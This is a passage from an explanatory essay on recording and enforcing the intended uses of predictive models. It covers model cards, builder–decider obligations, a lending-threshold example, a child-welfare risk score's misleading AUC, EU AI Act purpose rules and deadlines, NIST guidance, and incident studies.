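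Unlike the specimen, which starts from a decision, a model card describes a model. The builder often doesn't know what a buyer will do with the model. The 2019 model card headings don't include permitted actions or triggers for a new review, so the buyer has to add them.

Most of the evidence on how fully people complete model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 32,111 cards, which found that fewer than half of the models had a card and that developers rarely filled in the section on limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered technical matters such as architecture and test results, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Popular models seem to do little better. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords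 and found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them, though a keyword search can't show whether those sections are useful.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined roughly 98,000 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model, and found the intended-use field empty in all of them. Many model cards do describe intended uses, so the software that compiled the lists probably never copied the information across. An institution that relied on the lists would still miss it.

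These numbers may not apply to the models that hospitals and employers buy, because many models on Hugging Face are experiments that nobody uses to make decisions about people.

There is less evidence on whether people follow a record of intended use, and even a clear legal limit can fail. Buenos Aires was allowed to use its facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that technical examinations that a court ordered in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. The breach came to light only because civil society groups had brought a constitutional challenge, which gave experts access to the system.

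### What builders and deciders must tell each other

Someone must also be responsible for making sure a restriction is kept. In *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) divide the work between a builder, who estimates something unknown about a person, and a decider, who chooses what to do with the estimate. The two are often in different departments or companies. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that a prediction alone is neither fair nor unfair, because it affects no one until somebody acts on it.

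They illustrate this with a bank. Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay, α the bank's profit if they do, β its loss if they don't, and γ what it could earn by investing the money elsewhere. The bank expects to gain pα − (1 − p)β from the loan, so it should lend when this is more than γ, which means when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Suppose a bank makes $100 on a repaid loan, loses $900 on a default and could earn $20 by using the money elsewhere. Its cut-off for the predicted chance of repayment is 920/1,000, or 92%. If it raises its interest rate and makes $250 on each repaid loan, the cut-off falls to 920/1,150, or 80%, assuming the higher rate doesn't cause more defaults. The model is the same, but applicants with a predicted chance between 80% and 92% now get loans. If most of them belong to one group, the gap in approval rates changes, so a fairness test done at the old cut-off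 no longer applies.

The example also shows why the builder should supply probabilities instead of a yes or no. A builder who didn't know the bank's costs might say yes to anyone above 50%, and the bank would lose money on many of them.

Scantamburlo and colleagues set out the least that each side has to provide:

| The decider's aim | Decider tells builder | Builder tells decider |
|---|---|---|
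| The most profitable decisions | The target variable | The model, how well it performs, and how to convert its scores into probabilities |
| The same, within a limit on unfairness between groups | The target variable and which groups to compare | The model, how well it performs, how to convert its scores into probabilities for each group, and how each group is spread across the range of probabilities |

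With the last item, the decider can work out how many people they would admit from each group at any cut-off. The builder could instead train the fairness requirement into the model, but then the decider may have to choose the decision rule in advance and be unable to change it later.

On this account, Infinite Campus acted within its role when it declined to recommend a cutoff to Nevada, provided the state had the information to choose one well. Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decider ultimately responsible for fair decisions, but they stress how much the decider depends on the builder.

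Their list is a minimum and leaves out some things a use record needs. It omits the population for simplicity, and it has no place for excluded uses. It also covers only what the decider tells the builder about the target. At CarCorp, the data scientists kept replacing the target because they couldn't get the data, so a builder should also tell the decider how the final target differs from the one the decider asked for. The decider can't easily make up for a poor target later, because moving the cut-off won't show whom the target misses.

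### A child-welfare score and its AUC

A national government in Latin America used a model whose users needed this sort of information. Eticas, an auditing organisation, audited the model in 2019 and 2020 for the family policy ministry. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for Eticas, described its findings in 2026 without naming the country.

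The model scored 3.9 million children, using 280 variables from sources such as education and criminal records. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children at highest estimated risk. The system was meant to find children whose rights were in danger, but it predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family. The developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best.

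Many children suffer serious harm without being separated from their families. A programme may have no room, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of the case. The alerts therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled the agency's past cases and were likely to miss children the state had never noticed.

The model's reported AUC ("area under the curve", also called AU-ROC) was 0.94. To draw the curve, an analyst tries every cut-off and plots the share of separated children the model would flag against the share of other children it would flag by mistake. An AUC of 0.94 means that if one separated child and one other child were picked at random, the model would give the separated child the higher score about 94% of the time.

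Every pair contains one child who was separated and one who was not, so the AUC does not reflect how rare separation is. In this country it happened to about 3 children in 1,000. The AUC also covers all cut-offs, but caseworkers see alerts at only one. At that cut-off, the model flagged 73% of the children who were separated. The table applies these rates to 100,000 children.

| Per 100,000 children | Separated | Not separated | Total |
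|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the alerts are for a child who is later separated. If separation were a hundred times as common, and the model had the same AUC, detection rate and false positive rate, 87% of its alerts would be correct. Someone who saw only the AUC of 0.94 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

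Scoring a whole population raises the AUC, because most children are plainly at low risk and easy to rank. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the inflated AUC to the rarity of the event, which is slightly imprecise because rarity alone doesn't raise it. But they are right to worry that a caseworker who reads 0.94 as "94 percent accurate" may set aside a child who has no alert. Accuracy would be no better a guide, because a model that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.7% of children.

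Picking 5% of children at random would find 15 of the 300, and the model's alerts found nearly 15 times as many. That might justify using the alerts to offer families voluntary help, but it wouldn't justify treating a child without an alert as safe.

The audit also found a mismatch in the population. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, out of the training and test data, but the system still scored them every month. The developers had also left out whether a child was indigenous, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risks. The omission mainly made this difference harder to monitor.

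The auditors recommended telling every user what the target was, giving them the detection rate instead of the AUC, and collecting indigenous and migrant status only to evaluate the model. They don't know whether the ministry did any of this. Their account is hard to check because it summarises their own unpublished report on an unnamed system.

### What the EU and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act gives legal weight to a system's stated purpose. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. A company that advertises a tool for screening tenants would therefore struggle to rely on a line in the manual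 that rules out that use.

The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider the risks of such misuse too. If the water company's model were high-risk, its provider would have to consider the chance that debt collectors would ask for the scores.

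Article 25 covers a change of purpose. Suppose the sales firm had bought its budget forecast from a vendor. Forecasting a budget isn't a high-risk use, but deciding on promotions is. If the personnel department used the forecast to choose managers, the firm would legally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties, such as testing and documentation. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a firm can also become the provider of such a system by selling someone else's under its own name or by substantially modifying it.

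The original vendor would stop being the provider, but it would still have to cooperate and hand over information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This gives vendors a reason to write down excluded uses. But the exclusion protects the vendor more than it protects the staff, because the firm would then have to test the model without the vendor's help.

Most of this doesn't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The National Law Review reports that these are the systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives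 the later date for AI built into products, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the new bans.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans, including predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
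| Bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the first five rows apply. The AI Act doesn't yet require the provider of a hiring model to document its purpose, or an employer to keep to that purpose. A deployer that changes the purpose would take on duties that aren't yet in force. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

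Even then, outsiders may learn little. The Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that authorities do not have to publish the reports, and that the definition of "serious" excludes many harms most people would consider serious.

The main American guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Of its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), Map deals with purpose. Under Map, an organisation should document what a system is for, where it will run, which laws and expectations apply, the limits of its output, and how people will use and oversee that output. It should also document evidence of construct validation, which the AI Act's definition of purpose doesn't mention. By the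 end of Map, the organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead. However, it can adopt the framework without showing anyone this documentation.

### Incidents within the intended purpose

Use restrictions can prevent only the harms that come from breaking them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents of harm caused by AI and sorted them using terms from the AI Act. Language models read the reports on each incident and first identified the purpose for which the provider presented the system. Harm from using the system for that purpose counted as within its purpose, even if it came from errors, bias or bad design. Harm from using it for something else counted as misuse by the deployer, a user or an outsider. Under these rules, the harm from the health-cost algorithm would be within its purpose, while using COMPAS to sentence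 people would probably be misuse by a deployer.

The paper doesn't report how the incidents divided between the two, although its public dataset includes the labels. It reports agreement between its two model coders for five other labels but not for this one, so it is hard to know how reliable these labels are.

The nearest figure it does report is for a risk category called "malicious actors and misuse", which covers fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. This category made up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the study analysed in detail, all of which involved a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, nobody had named a company or other organisation behind the system, so the study couldn't match them to any filings.

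Neither percentage measures how often people depart from an intended purpose. The malicious category could include a surveillance system that works as advertised, and it would exclude a judge who uses a risk score for sentencing in good faith. Still, the figures suggest two limits to what use restrictions can prevent. Most recorded harm involving large companies doesn't come from deliberate abuse of the system, so a ban on malicious use wouldn't prevent most of it. A restriction written in a model card also won't stop someone who is running a scam.

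Restrictions seem most useful for the cases in between, where a court, employer or agency means well but might otherwise gradually start using a model for a new purpose. The study does not report how many such cases there are.

Its main subject was whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company never gave such a warning, either before or after the incident. Companies had warned investors beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. Large companies may find a single deployed tool too minor to mention to investors, so the gap doesn't prove that deployers overlook the risks. But it is consistent with the worry that deciders know less about a model's dangers than its builders do. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Allmendinger and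 colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of model cards with real incidents, which found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

### Finding out how people use the model

Since institutions seldom report their own failures, someone has to check how models are actually used. Dai and colleagues mention that New Orleans police used facial recognition software that the city had banned. Testing the software wouldn't have revealed this, because the harm came from using it, not from any particular error.

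A use can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT that found mentions of therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The analysis couldn't establish how common such use was or what caused the increase, but the trend was visible almost as it happened. A trigger such as "any new action" would have missed the change, because no manager had approved a new action.

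Providers who run a model on their own servers can watch for such changes. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups conversations with Claude into clusters to find uses that nobody anticipated. A developer who releases a model for download usually can't monitor its use, so the deployer has to.

For the water company, checking could be fairly easy. Once a quarter, the record's owner could list everyone who had opened the scores and ask what they did with them. The owner could also compare households with the same number of missed bills and see whether those with high scores were more likely to lose their supply. If they were, someone might be using the scores to decide whom to cut off.
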